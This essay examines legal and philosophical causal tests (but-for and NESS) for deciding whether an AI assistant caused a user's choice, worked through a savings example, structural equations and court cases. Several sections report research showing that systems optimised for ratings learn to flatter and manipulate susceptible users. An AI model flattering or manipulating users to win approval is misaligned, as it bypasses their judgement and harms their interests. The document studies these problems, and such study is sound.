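# Causal tests for attributing unintended manipulation to AI systems

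## Unintended manipulation and what a causal test has to decide

Unintended manipulation is influence by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that bypasses or impairs a user's judgement, although no designer or deployer meant it to. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models and recommender systems that choose what people see on video sites, social media and news feeds. People now consult such systems about money, health and politics. When a decision turns out badly, someone may ask whether the system in fact helped bring it about. This is a question of factual cause, which comes before any question of fault or liability.

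Courts and philosophers use several tests for causation. Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Under the NESS test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Under the material-contribution test, a more than negligible contribution is enough. Some rules require even less. A likely effect can be enough under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, and other rules let the court presume a causal link. The tests mostly agree on simple cases, but they give different answers when other causes would have produced the same choice anyway, when no single decision lies behind the influence, and when a system shifts many users' choices slightly.

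Suppose Ana is thinking of moving her savings into a risky fund. She describes the plan to an AI assistant, which replies that it is a good one. A friend also urges her to buy the fund, and her news feed is full of stories about people who made money from it. Ana moves her savings. Nobody at the company behind the assistant wanted her to buy the fund. The assistant agreed with her because the company had trained it on user ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly.

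### How a system can manipulate when nobody means it to

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe how AI systems can become manipulative without anyone intending it. Language models can reproduce the manipulation that is common in the human writing they learn from. Developers also optimise systems for approval, clicks or watch time, and if exploiting users' weaknesses raises the score, training tends to strengthen that behaviour whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, a recommender might steer users into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already put so many hours into it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced the effect in simulation, where their models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when only 2%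 of users were susceptible.

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by four features (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. We can check for an incentive by drawing a diagram of the system's actions, the user's state of mind and the training objective. If a path runs from the actions to the objective through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state. For Ana's assistant, the path runs from the reply, through her pleasure with it, to her rating. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since a system may have had too little training to exploit it. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, since a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, manipulate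 by luck.

By intent, Carroll and colleagues mean the system's intent, not the designers'. A system has intent in their sense if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind or moral status, and they do not excuse its designers. Manipulation can therefore be intended in this sense even if no human involved intended it. Considering intent helps separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as a harmful move that a system stumbles on once while trying things out. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

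Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. If a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she does not. Ana knows that she is talking to a machine, but not that ratings made it so ready to agree. Whether the influence is covert depends on how much she would have to understand to count as aware of it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer holds in every context.

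Carroll and colleagues use a definition of harm under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline to compare with the actual situation. A person's state before she met the system is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. What she would have done without the system is a better one, but "without" is vague. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Any causal test that compares what happened with what would have happened has the same problem.

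### Why trickery is too narrow

Much of the philosophical literature identifies manipulation by the manipulator's aims. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes three broad families of accounts, based on bypassed reason, trickery and pressure. On the trickery account, manipulating someone means tricking her into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Iago's scheming against Othello is the standard example. If the trickery account is right and requires an intention to trick, the assistant did not manipulate Ana, because nobody was trying to trick her.

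Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that an account built on such intentions misses real cases. Suppose a website owner who cares only about sales lets software test several page designs on visitors and automatically adopt the winner. The winning design may exploit visitors, and in that case the owner has manipulated them through carelessness about how the page influences them. An AI system may also be the source of the influence itself, with no intentions or only opaque ones. Its influence then does not count as manipulation under the trickery account, although the effect on the user may be the same.

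Klenk's alternative is an indifference criterion. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect on a person, and the aim of revealing reasons to her does not explain the choice of means. The aim need not be a mental state. A plain-language version written for Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) replaces what a person intended with what a system optimises for. Ana's assistant fits this description well, because training selected its replies for the ratings they earned, and giving users good reasons mattered only so far as it pleased them.

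Klenk concedes that the criterion may be too broad. A system that merely predicts text does not aim to reveal reasons either, so all generative AI might count as manipulative, and the criterion would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. For Ana, that would presumably be a reply that set out the fund's risks, which clearly differs from the actual reply. The difference would be much harder to identify where competent advisers disagree.

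Klenk also disagrees with Carroll and colleagues about covertness. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking may manipulate buyers who know what the smell is for. This objection is a good reason to define unintended manipulation by its effect on judgement and leave secrecy out. But that definition has problems too. People accept testimony without much deliberation, as Klenk points out, and nobody calls that manipulation. Peer pressure, meanwhile, can manipulate people without bypassing their deliberation. Adding "or impairs" to the definition helps with part of this, because it covers influence that enters a person's deliberation and makes it worse.

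### Persuasion, side effects and the limits of a causal test

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and as succeeding only if these withstand the person's own scrutiny. If Ana's friend shows her the fund's record and she finds it convincing, the friend has persuaded her, even if the fund collapses a month later. Influence can also be a mere side effect. Suppose an assistant mentions the fund as an example while answering a question about tax, and a user who had never heard of it invests in it. The answer influenced her, but nothing in the system's design or training favoured mentioning the fund because of its effect on her. Klenk, like most writers, does not count such purely accidental influence as manipulation.

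A causal test cannot make either of these distinctions. It determines whether the system caused the choice, but an honest argument can cause a choice just as flattery can.

Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that a model can use manipulative cues much less often without a significant loss of influence. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, and then made decisions about public policy, finance or health. In some chats the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In others it had the same covert goal of changing the person's mind, but was not given those instructions and was warned not to deceive. On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues with the instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet on three of the four outcome measures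 both versions moved people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the finance task, which is close to Ana's situation, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and both versions changed more minds than the cards did.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two versions worked equally well. The cards were also slanted, so the experiment compared a chat with another one-sided source, not with no influence. Still, the researchers could measure an effect on choices without knowing how much of it came from manipulation, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

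Showing that conduct was manipulative is not enough either. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. If Iago had been honest and Othello had come to believe in his wife's infidelity because of a bad dream, the belief would have been tragic but not manipulated. This should also hold if Iago had schemed but the dream alone had caused the belief. To say that the assistant manipulated Ana into buying the fund, one has to show that its reply was manipulative and that it helped produce her decision.

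### What causes such choices, what caused this one, and who must answer for it

More than three thousand women sued Pfizer in litigation that began in 2014, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the case to distinguish general causation from specific causation. The women had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it caused theirs. The court found general causation unproven for the three lower doses but left the question open for the highest. The plaintiffs in the two test cases also failed to show specific causation.

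Experiments answer the general question comparatively well, because researchers can give a treatment to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. The question about a single case is harder in principle. Dawid and Musio imagine a patient, Juanita, who took Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. Both events are known, and the only uncertainty is whether the first caused the second. According to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), expert evidence about groups bears on such a case only indirectly. Similarly, an experiment could establish that agreeable assistants push users towards risky funds without establishing whether the assistant pushed Ana towards one.

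Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one, and an AI system can meet this condition. In their view, an AI system cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person, or morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for liability and moral responsibility. Showing that the assistant helped to cause Ana's choice would therefore not settle whether its developer is liable or morally responsible for it.

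"The assistant caused it" can also refer to several different causes. It could mean the particular reply, as opposed to a neutral one; the model, as opposed to one less inclined to agree; the company's choice to train on ratings instead of, say, expert assessments; or its decision to release the product at all. Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. Proof that the reply influenced Ana would not show that training on ratings did, if a model trained another way would have written the same reply.

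### The savings case in equations

Structural equations can distinguish these candidates. They specify how each variable depends on others, so one can change a variable and compute the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, they are currently the most popular way of explaining how causation relates to claims about what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables with their possible values, plus an equation for each endogenous variable, meaning one whose value the model determines. The other variables are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine their values. In Ana's case, every variable is either 1 or 0.

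| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| T | The company trains on user ratings | Outside the model |
| L | The company releases the assistant | Outside the model |
| M | The model is inclined to agree with users | M = T |
| A | The assistant's reply pushes Ana towards the fund | A = M × L |
| F | Her friend pushes her towards it | Outside the model |
| R | Her feed pushes her towards it | Outside the model |
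| D | Ana moves her savings | D = 1 if A + F + R ≥ 2, otherwise 0 |

Ana therefore moves her money if at least two of the three influences push her. In fact all three did, so A + F + R = 3 and D = 1.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. It sets the chosen variable to a new value by hand, leaves the remaining equations unchanged and calculates the consequences. If T is set to 0, for example, M becomes 0, and then A becomes 0, while F and R keep their values. The dependence runs only one way, so setting A to 0 by hand, as if someone had blocked the reply, changes nothing about how the company trained the model.

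The equation for D has no term for the quality of an influence. If the assistant had instead made a careful and honest case for the same fund, and this had pushed Ana equally, A would still be 1 and D would be the same. We assumed in the example that the assistant's flattering reply was manipulative, and we cannot confirm or refute that with these equations.

The result of a causal test can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Causes and Explanations* defends this as a strength because it focuses the dispute where it belongs, on which model better represents the world, a question lawyers argue about all the time. For example, if the friend had recommended the fund only after hearing what the assistant thought of it, the equation for F would have to include A, and the assistant would have influenced Ana by two paths. In the savings case, the friend knew nothing of the assistant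 and the feed ran on separate software, so the three influences are independent.

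## The but-for test: would the user have chosen otherwise?

Under the but-for test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the savings case, the test compares Ana's decision (D) when the assistant's reply pushes her towards the fund (A = 1) with her decision when it does not (A = 0), holding fixed everything that does not depend on A. The reply is a but-for cause if D is 1 when A = 1 and 0 when A = 0. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court said the test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

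With all three influences present, the reply fails the test. Setting A to 0 leaves F + R = 2, which is enough for Ana to move her savings anyway. The friend's advice and the news feed fail for the same reason, so none of the three is a but-for cause. Without the news feed's influence (R = 0), the total would have been 2 with the reply and 1 without it. Removing the reply would have changed D from 1 to 0, so the reply would have passed. The friend's advice would have passed too, which is possible because an outcome can have several but-for causes.

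### Why courts start with it

The standard English illustration is Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee (1968). On 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen went to a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them but told a nurse by telephone to send them home to see their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge found that the hospital had breached its standard of care but was not liable, because Mr Barnett would have had little or no chance of receiving the antidote in time even if the doctor had admitted him.

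American courts start from the same test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a law that set a minimum sentence of 20 years for a drug dealer if a death "results from" the drug. Joshua Banka had died after taking several drugs, including heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it. The Court held that a contribution was not enough, because in ordinary English a result is something that would not have happened otherwise. In the Court's baseball example, everyone agrees that a 1–0 victory resulted from the team's one home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 victory resulted from a home run by the team's first batter. Ana's decision with all three influences present resembles the 5–2 game.

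The test also fits the purpose of compensation. A court awarding tort damages tries to put the claimant where she would have been without the wrong, so it has to work out where that is. If the friend and the feed would have led Ana to move her savings without the assistant's help, making the company pay for her losses would leave her better off than if its assistant had done nothing wrong.

The use of randomised trials in science also supports the but-for test. Nobody can observe what the same user would do after a flattering reply and after a neutral one, but researchers can estimate the average difference by assigning the replies at random. Suppose 40% of users move their money after the flattering reply and 30% after the neutral one. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 10 users in every 100 would move their money only after the flattering reply, and the number is higher if some would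 move it only after the neutral one. The experiment does not identify these users. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls such trials the gold standard for establishing a causal connection. He also notes that lawyers have criticised the but-for test for decades and that it has been "remarkably persistent".

### Choosing the baseline

The definition does not say what should replace the thing we remove. *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff, 2022) illustrates this with a water glass that shatters when someone drops it on a kitchen floor. Whether the glass would have shattered if she had not dropped it depends on what she would have done instead. It would not have shattered if she had kept hold of it, but it would have if she had thrown it at the wall. In conversation we usually know which alternative the speaker has in mind, but the parties to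 a court case may disagree about it.

Both sides in Bostock could apply the but-for test correctly and still reach opposite results, because they compared the employee with different people. One question in the case was whether an employer who fires a man for being gay fires him because of his sex. The majority changed the employee's sex but kept his partners' sex the same, so it compared him with a straight woman. The employer would not have fired her, so his sex was a but-for cause. The employers' side and the US Department of Justice wanted to compare him with a lesbian. If the employer would have fired her as well, changing the employee's sex makes no difference.

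The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose the feed is silent and, without the assistant, she would have asked an online forum, whose members would have urged her to buy. We can add a variable G for the forum's push and set G = 1 − L, because she turns to the forum only if the company has not released the assistant. She moves her savings if A + F + R + G is at least 2.

| Situation | Reply (A) | Friend (F) | Feed (R) | Forum (G) | Total | Decision (D) |
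|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant (actual) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The flattering assistant was a but-for cause of Ana's decision when compared with a neutral assistant, but not when compared with no assistant. The company's choice to train on user ratings was therefore a but-for cause of her decision, but its choice to release the product was not.

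Courts in tort cases usually use the first kind of baseline. As Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff explain, the question is whether the damage would have happened without the negligent action, not whether it would have happened without the action as such. In Barnett, the judge compared what happened with what would have happened if the hospital had treated the patient properly, rather than if there had been no hospital. Similarly, if the company was free to offer an assistant but should not have trained it to flatter, the right comparison is with an assistant that does not flatter.

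This choice of baseline isolates the feature that people object to. It also stops a company from defending itself by pointing to other bad advice its customers would have found. If every rival's assistant also flattered users, and the baseline were the user switching to a rival, no company's assistant would count as a cause, however many users moved their savings.

The drawback is that someone has to decide how the defendant should have behaved before anyone can answer the causal question. Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff think courts cannot avoid this judgment and should state it openly. Even then, there may be several acceptable alternatives. The assistant could have set out the fund's risks or declined to give financial advice. If it had declined, Ana might have gone to the forum after all and bought the fund. Unintended manipulation can also occur without any breach of duty. If the company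 tested its assistant with reasonable care and still missed the flattery, there is no breach to remove. Klenk's suggestion of comparing the actual output with one that aimed to reveal reasons is useful here, because that baseline does not depend on anyone's fault.

The no-assistant baseline measures the effect of the whole product, so it is the natural comparison for a regulator deciding whether to allow an assistant on the market, or for a user wondering whether she would be better off without one. It also requires no view about what a good reply would have been. However, it does not distinguish flattery from honest help. If the assistant had given Ana accurate information that persuaded her to buy, and she would otherwise have asked nobody, the information would count as a cause just as flattery would. The result also depends on which substitutes are available, which has little to do with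 how the assistant treated her.

The neutral reply is the better baseline for attributing manipulation, because the complaint is about how the assistant influenced Ana, not about the assistant's existence. But anyone who reports a but-for verdict should state the baseline used. This also applies to verdicts under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, which refers to decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, and to experimental results, where the control group is the baseline.

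### The reply can be rerun, but the decision cannot

To win a claim against the company, Ana would have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. She would have to show both that the assistant would have replied differently if the company had acted differently and that she would then have left her savings alone.

Legal writing on AI has mostly focused on the first part. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, warns that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be hard to prove that the harm would not have occurred but for the way the defendant trained, developed or deployed the system.

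*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that causation tests fail when the AI is opaque. One of its examples is an investment firm whose AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To sue for fraud, the firm must show that it relied on the lie. Lawyers could question a human investor and read her emails, but with an AI the firm needs a saved copy of the system as it was when it bought the shares, so that an expert can change the inputs and see whether the decision changes. Bathaee thought that even a saved copy would not help with the most opaque systems, because nobody could tell how much weight they gave to any piece of information.

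That last step seems too pessimistic for the but-for test. An expert can remove the false statement from the inputs and run the system again to learn whether it would still have bought the shares. She does not need to understand its inner workings, although she may need many runs if its outputs vary at random. English lawyers have since come to a similar view. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, examines harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published it in July 2026. It is not binding, but lawyers expect it to influence judges. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the statement envisages experts reviewing the prompts and running different scenarios to find out how the AI reached its output.

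An expert could take the saved model, give it Ana's messages up to the crucial reply, and sample that reply a thousand times. The expert could then do the same with a model that the company had trained differently. If the first model endorsed the fund in 900 runs and the second in 50, this would be strong evidence that the training affected the reply. But a developer may never have built a second model, and building one for a lawsuit could be expensive. Long conversations are even harder to test, because once a rerun produces a different reply, someone has to guess what Ana would have typed next.

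All this depends on records. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early on how to preserve evidence such as audit logs and testing documentation, and notes that a system's reasoning may not be recoverable afterwards. If records are missing, the claimant may be helped by a principle of "claimant benevolence", which Mandagere (2026) describes in *You could be liable for not using AI*. Under this principle, a court reads the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach caused the difficulty of proof. The taskforce suggests that it could apply to a developer who should have ensured that certain inputs were recorded but did not.

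The second part of the proof concerns what Ana would have done after a neutral reply. Nobody can test this directly, because she made the decision once, in circumstances that no longer exist. If a court asks her now, her answer may reflect how the fund has performed since and her interest in winning the claim. Experiments on similar savers would provide only indirect evidence about her.

Bathaee treated human decision-makers as the easier case because they can testify and they leave a trail of documents. Testimony and documents are good for finding out what Ana read and what she thought about it, but less useful for finding out what she would have done otherwise. If the assistant influenced her without her noticing, her testimony may be of very little use. A court would have to rely on indirect evidence. Her claim would be stronger if she had hesitated for months and then moved the money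 an hour after the reply, and weaker if she had already filled in the transfer form and asked the assistant only for reassurance.

Much depends on the standard of proof. One expert in Burrage said that Banka's death would have been much less likely without the heroin. This was not enough, because the prosecution had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. Similar testimony might have been enough in a civil claim, where causation only has to be more likely than not.

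Wagner hopes that AI itself will make causation easier to prove. By "causal AI" he means software that can distinguish causes from mere correlations in existing data, without a new experiment. Such software could help researchers study assistants, since companies hold records of vast numbers of conversations. But he expects it to help mainly with general causation, and Ana must also prove specific causation. He also points out that a factor missing from the data can mislead the software. For instance, people already keen on risky funds may be more likely both to ask an assistant for encouragement and to buy.

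The opacity of AI is therefore only part of the problem, and probably the easier part. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce considers it no harder to establish why an outcome occurred in cases with AI than in cases without it. That seems right about Ana's own decision. If a human broker had flattered her into buying the fund, she would find it just as hard to prove that she would otherwise have kept her savings where they were.

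### Does the test admit too many causes?

Ana would not have moved her savings if she had never had any, or if her bank had not offered transfers. The savings and the transfer service are both but-for causes of her decision, but nobody would blame either for it. In March v Stramare (1991), Justice Deane of the High Court of Australia observed that having a head is a necessary condition of being decapitated, but is not the cause. The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that the test "can be a sweeping standard".

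The usual reply is that the but-for test is only the first of two filters. In *Burrage*, the Court divided causation into actual cause and legal cause, often called proximate cause. The second filter removes causes that are too remote or that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. Wagner describes it as a normative analysis of how much of the harm a defendant should answer for.

Not all judges separate the two so cleanly. In the Australian case, a drunk driver crashed into a truck parked along the centre line of a six-lane road and sued the truck's driver and the driver's employer. Four of the five judges held that the but-for test should not be the only test of causation, and that common sense and value judgements also had a place. Justice McHugh wanted to keep but-for as the only test and to consider policy separately, when deciding how far liability should extend. His division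 suits the question about Ana better. If we let our view of the company's behaviour influence our finding on whether the reply was a cause, we can no longer use that finding as independent support for blaming the company.

The second filter may not work well for AI, though, and critics disagree about whether it would block too many claims or too few. Bathaee feared that it would block too many, because if even a system's creator cannot foresee what it will do, no reasonable person could. *AI and the Law* suggests that it might block too few, because people expect AI systems to do unexpected things, so perhaps every harm they cause is foreseeable. In its example, a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests injures an infant while cleaning. The makers could argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but negligence law does not require them to foresee the exact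 mechanism, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable.

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* for looking at what each party knew about the system's tendencies. Ordinary users are poor at predicting how an AI will behave, whereas its creators can test it, though they currently have little incentive to. This seems the most workable approach to the savings case. If the company knew, or could easily have found out, that training on ratings makes a model agree with users' plans, then bad decisions by users who trusted that agreement were a foreseeable kind of harm, even if the company did not foresee Ana or her fund in particular. The taskforce's position is compatible with this. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers developers or deployers highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts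 of that kind were unforeseeable.

### Does it miss redundant causes?

With all three influences present, the test finds that none of the assistant, the friend and the feed caused Ana's decision, even though the decision had a cause. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises a similar example from the taskforce's statement. Two waste plants, one run by an AI system, negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The statement treats neither plant as a but-for cause, but that is correct only if either plant's waste would have been enough by itself. If it took waste from both plants to cross the threshold, each plant is a but-for cause.

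Defenders of the but-for test can answer that D describes the outcome too coarsely, because it records only whether Ana moved her savings, not when or how much. Suppose the other two pushes alone would have led her to move £10,000 into the fund on Friday, but with the assistant's reply she moved £12,000 on Monday of that week. The reply is then a but-for cause of the extra £2,000 and of the earlier date. If the fund fell sharply on Wednesday, the date could matter more than the amount.

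Courts already describe some outcomes this way. Everyone dies eventually, so a court deciding whether a poison caused a death asks whether the person would still have died at that time without the poison. A finer description also suits compensation, because the company would pay only for the losses its assistant added.

But a more detailed description of the outcome gives it more but-for causes. If the outcome is that Ana moved £12,000 at 10:42 on Monday, then a slow web page that delayed her by two minutes is one of them. We could sensibly exclude such causes by counting only differences that matter to her, such as how much she lost, but the test still fails when there are no such differences. If any two of the three pushes would have led Ana to move the same sum on the same day, the reply was not necessary under any reasonable description of her decision. Even in the £12,000 example, none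 of the three influences is a but-for cause of the first £10,000. Under the NESS test, we look for a cause of that £10,000 by checking whether the reply was necessary within a smaller set of the conditions that were present.

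## The NESS test: a necessary part of a sufficient set

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A sufficient set is a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome. Suppose again that any two of the three pushes would have led Ana to move her £10,000. The assistant's reply and the friend's advice were then enough together, whatever the feed was showing her, but the friend's advice alone was not. This makes the reply a necessary element of a sufficient set, so it was a cause of her decision. By the same reasoning, the friend's advice and the feed were causes too.

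A but-for cause is necessary given everything else that happened, while a NESS cause only has to be a necessary part of one sufficient set. A factor can therefore be a NESS cause even if another set, here the friend and the feed, would have produced the same decision.

The idea goes back to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who published *Causation in the Law* in 1959. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar idea, the INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The assistant's reply fits this description. It was insufficient because it would not have moved Ana by itself, but it was a necessary part of the pair it formed with the friend's advice. That pair was sufficient but unnecessary, because the friend's advice and the feed would also have been enough. Read literally, Mackie's wording excludes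 a factor that is sufficient by itself, such as one of two simultaneous fatal shots. The NESS test includes it, because a sufficient set can have a single element.

The legal scholar Richard Wright gave the test its name and its standard form in 1985. In 2011 he added that the set must be causally sufficient. For example, a bank's record of Ana's transfer is enough for us to infer that she decided to move her money, but the record did not cause that decision. Wright excludes such cases by appealing to causal laws, which run only from causes to effects. He is sceptical of accounts of causation built on structural equations, but Beckers (2020) argues in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that these equations can play the part of Wright's causal laws, since they too run in one direction.

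### The formal version, step by step

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states the test in terms of a candidate cause X = x, an outcome Y = y, and a group of other conditions W = w. The candidate directly causes the outcome if we can find a W that meets three conditions:

- X = x, W = w and Y = y all actually occurred.
- X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y, which means that Y = y whatever values the remaining variables take.
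- W = w without X = x is not sufficient for Y = y.

For Ana, let X be the reply and W the friend's advice. Both occurred, and she moved her savings. With A = 1 and F = 1, the total is 2 if the feed is silent and 3 if it is not, so D = 1 in either case. With only F = 1 fixed, the total could be as low as 1, and then D = 0. The reply passes. (For this purpose we treat the friend's and the feed's pushes as variables that we can set by hand, although nothing else in the model determines them.)

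The company's training method did not act on Ana directly, so showing that it caused her decision takes one more step. Beckers counts X as a NESS cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y. Training on ratings was sufficient to produce a model inclined to agree. That inclination and the product's release were together sufficient for the reply, but the release alone was not. The reply then helped cause the decision. The training and the release are therefore both NESS causes of Ana's decision. With all three pushes present, neither is a but-for cause.

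Every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. All the factors that directly determine an outcome, with the values they actually had, are together sufficient for it. If changing one of them would change the outcome, the rest are not sufficient without it, so it is a necessary element of the set. Beckers shows that this also holds for indirect causes, using a theorem from earlier work with Joost Vennekens. A court that moved from the but-for test to the NESS test would therefore still recognize every but-for cause, and would also recognize redundant causes.

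But the NESS test requires more evidence than the but-for test, because it depends on what Ana would have done in two situations that never arose, rather than one. We need to know that the reply and the friend would have moved her even without the feed, and that the friend alone would not have.

### Twenty people and a bus

The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned businesses that had lost money during the Covid-19 restrictions. Some of their insurance policies covered losses from cases of disease within 25 miles of the premises. The government had imposed national restrictions in response to all the cases in the country, and would probably have imposed them even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of a particular business. The insurers argued that the local cases had therefore caused none of that business's losses, because a cause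 must at least pass the but-for test.

The court rejected this argument with an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff, although 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient. The court said that if every cause had to pass the but-for test, it would follow that "no one's actions caused the bus to be destroyed", which is absurd. In another of Stapleton's examples, a board of directors votes unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough.

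The NESS test explains why each person who pushed is a cause. If it takes 14 people to move the bus, any 14 of the 20 form a sufficient set, and each member is necessary to that set because the other 13 could not move the bus alone. Everyone who pushed belongs to many such sets. Ana's decision has the same structure, since there were three influences and any two would have been enough.

The court concluded only that the concept of causation allows an event to be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. It did not adopt the NESS test as a general rule. It agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases, an event did not cause something that would have happened anyway, and it thought the main weakness of the but-for test was that it counts too many events as causes.

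The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005, final form published in 2010), an influential summary of American injury law, has a rule for such cases. Section 26 makes the but-for test the standard for factual cause. Section 27 adds an exception for several acts that would each have been a factual cause without the others. In that case, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) quotes it, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". The rule follows an old Minnesota case, Anderson, in which two fires merged and burned down a property. Sebok (2024) discusses cases with two wrongful causes and cases with one wrongful and one innocent cause. The second kind matters for Ana because her friend did nothing wrong.

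The wording of section 27 fits two fires, each of which could destroy a house, better than it fits three pushes, any two of which would be enough. The institute's commentary covers the second kind of case with an illustration in which three people lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain, and the force of any two would send it over. The commentary treats all three as factual causes. Ana's case has the same structure, with a savings account in place of the car.

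### What does "sufficient" mean?

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern objects that Wright's test lacks a definition of "sufficient", and that a proper definition will need a causal model. In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it. If Pamela dies of the poison, Claire's act is a cause, because the poisoning and the drinking are together sufficient for her death and the drinking alone is not. But suppose David shoots Pamela just after she drinks, and the shot kills her before the poison can work. The poison did not kill her, yet the poisoning and the drinking look just as sufficient as before, so Claire's act still seems to pass the test.

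This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. Wright answers that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect, so this condition belongs in the set. Halpern replies that the set is sufficient without it, because Pamela dies either way. He also doubts that such a list of conditions would ever end, since it might also have to include that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that no one gave her an antidote.

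Beckers's version solves the preemption problem, but only with a model, which Halpern argued the test needs. Suppose the model has a variable for whether the poison took effect, and Pamela dies if it did or if someone shot her. If we set this variable to 0 and remove the shot, she survives however much poison was in the tea. The poisoning and the drinking are therefore not sufficient by themselves. To be sufficient without the shot, a set would have to include the poison taking effect, which never happened. The shot is sufficient by itself, so it is the cause.

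Preemption differs from duplication, in which both causes operate. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two factories run by automated agents, each of which releases enough waste to leave a village without drinking water. If one factory starts production hours before the other, only the first is a cause, but if they start together, both are. The paper builds a version of the NESS test into a logic program, so that software checking an agent's planned actions can work out what those actions would cause.

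However, the formal version leaves some choices open. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* examines six ways to define sufficiency and two ways to define necessity. Some of the twelve combinations are equivalent and one is impossible to satisfy, which leaves six different definitions of a cause. Anyone who reports a NESS verdict should therefore state which definition they used, as well as which model.

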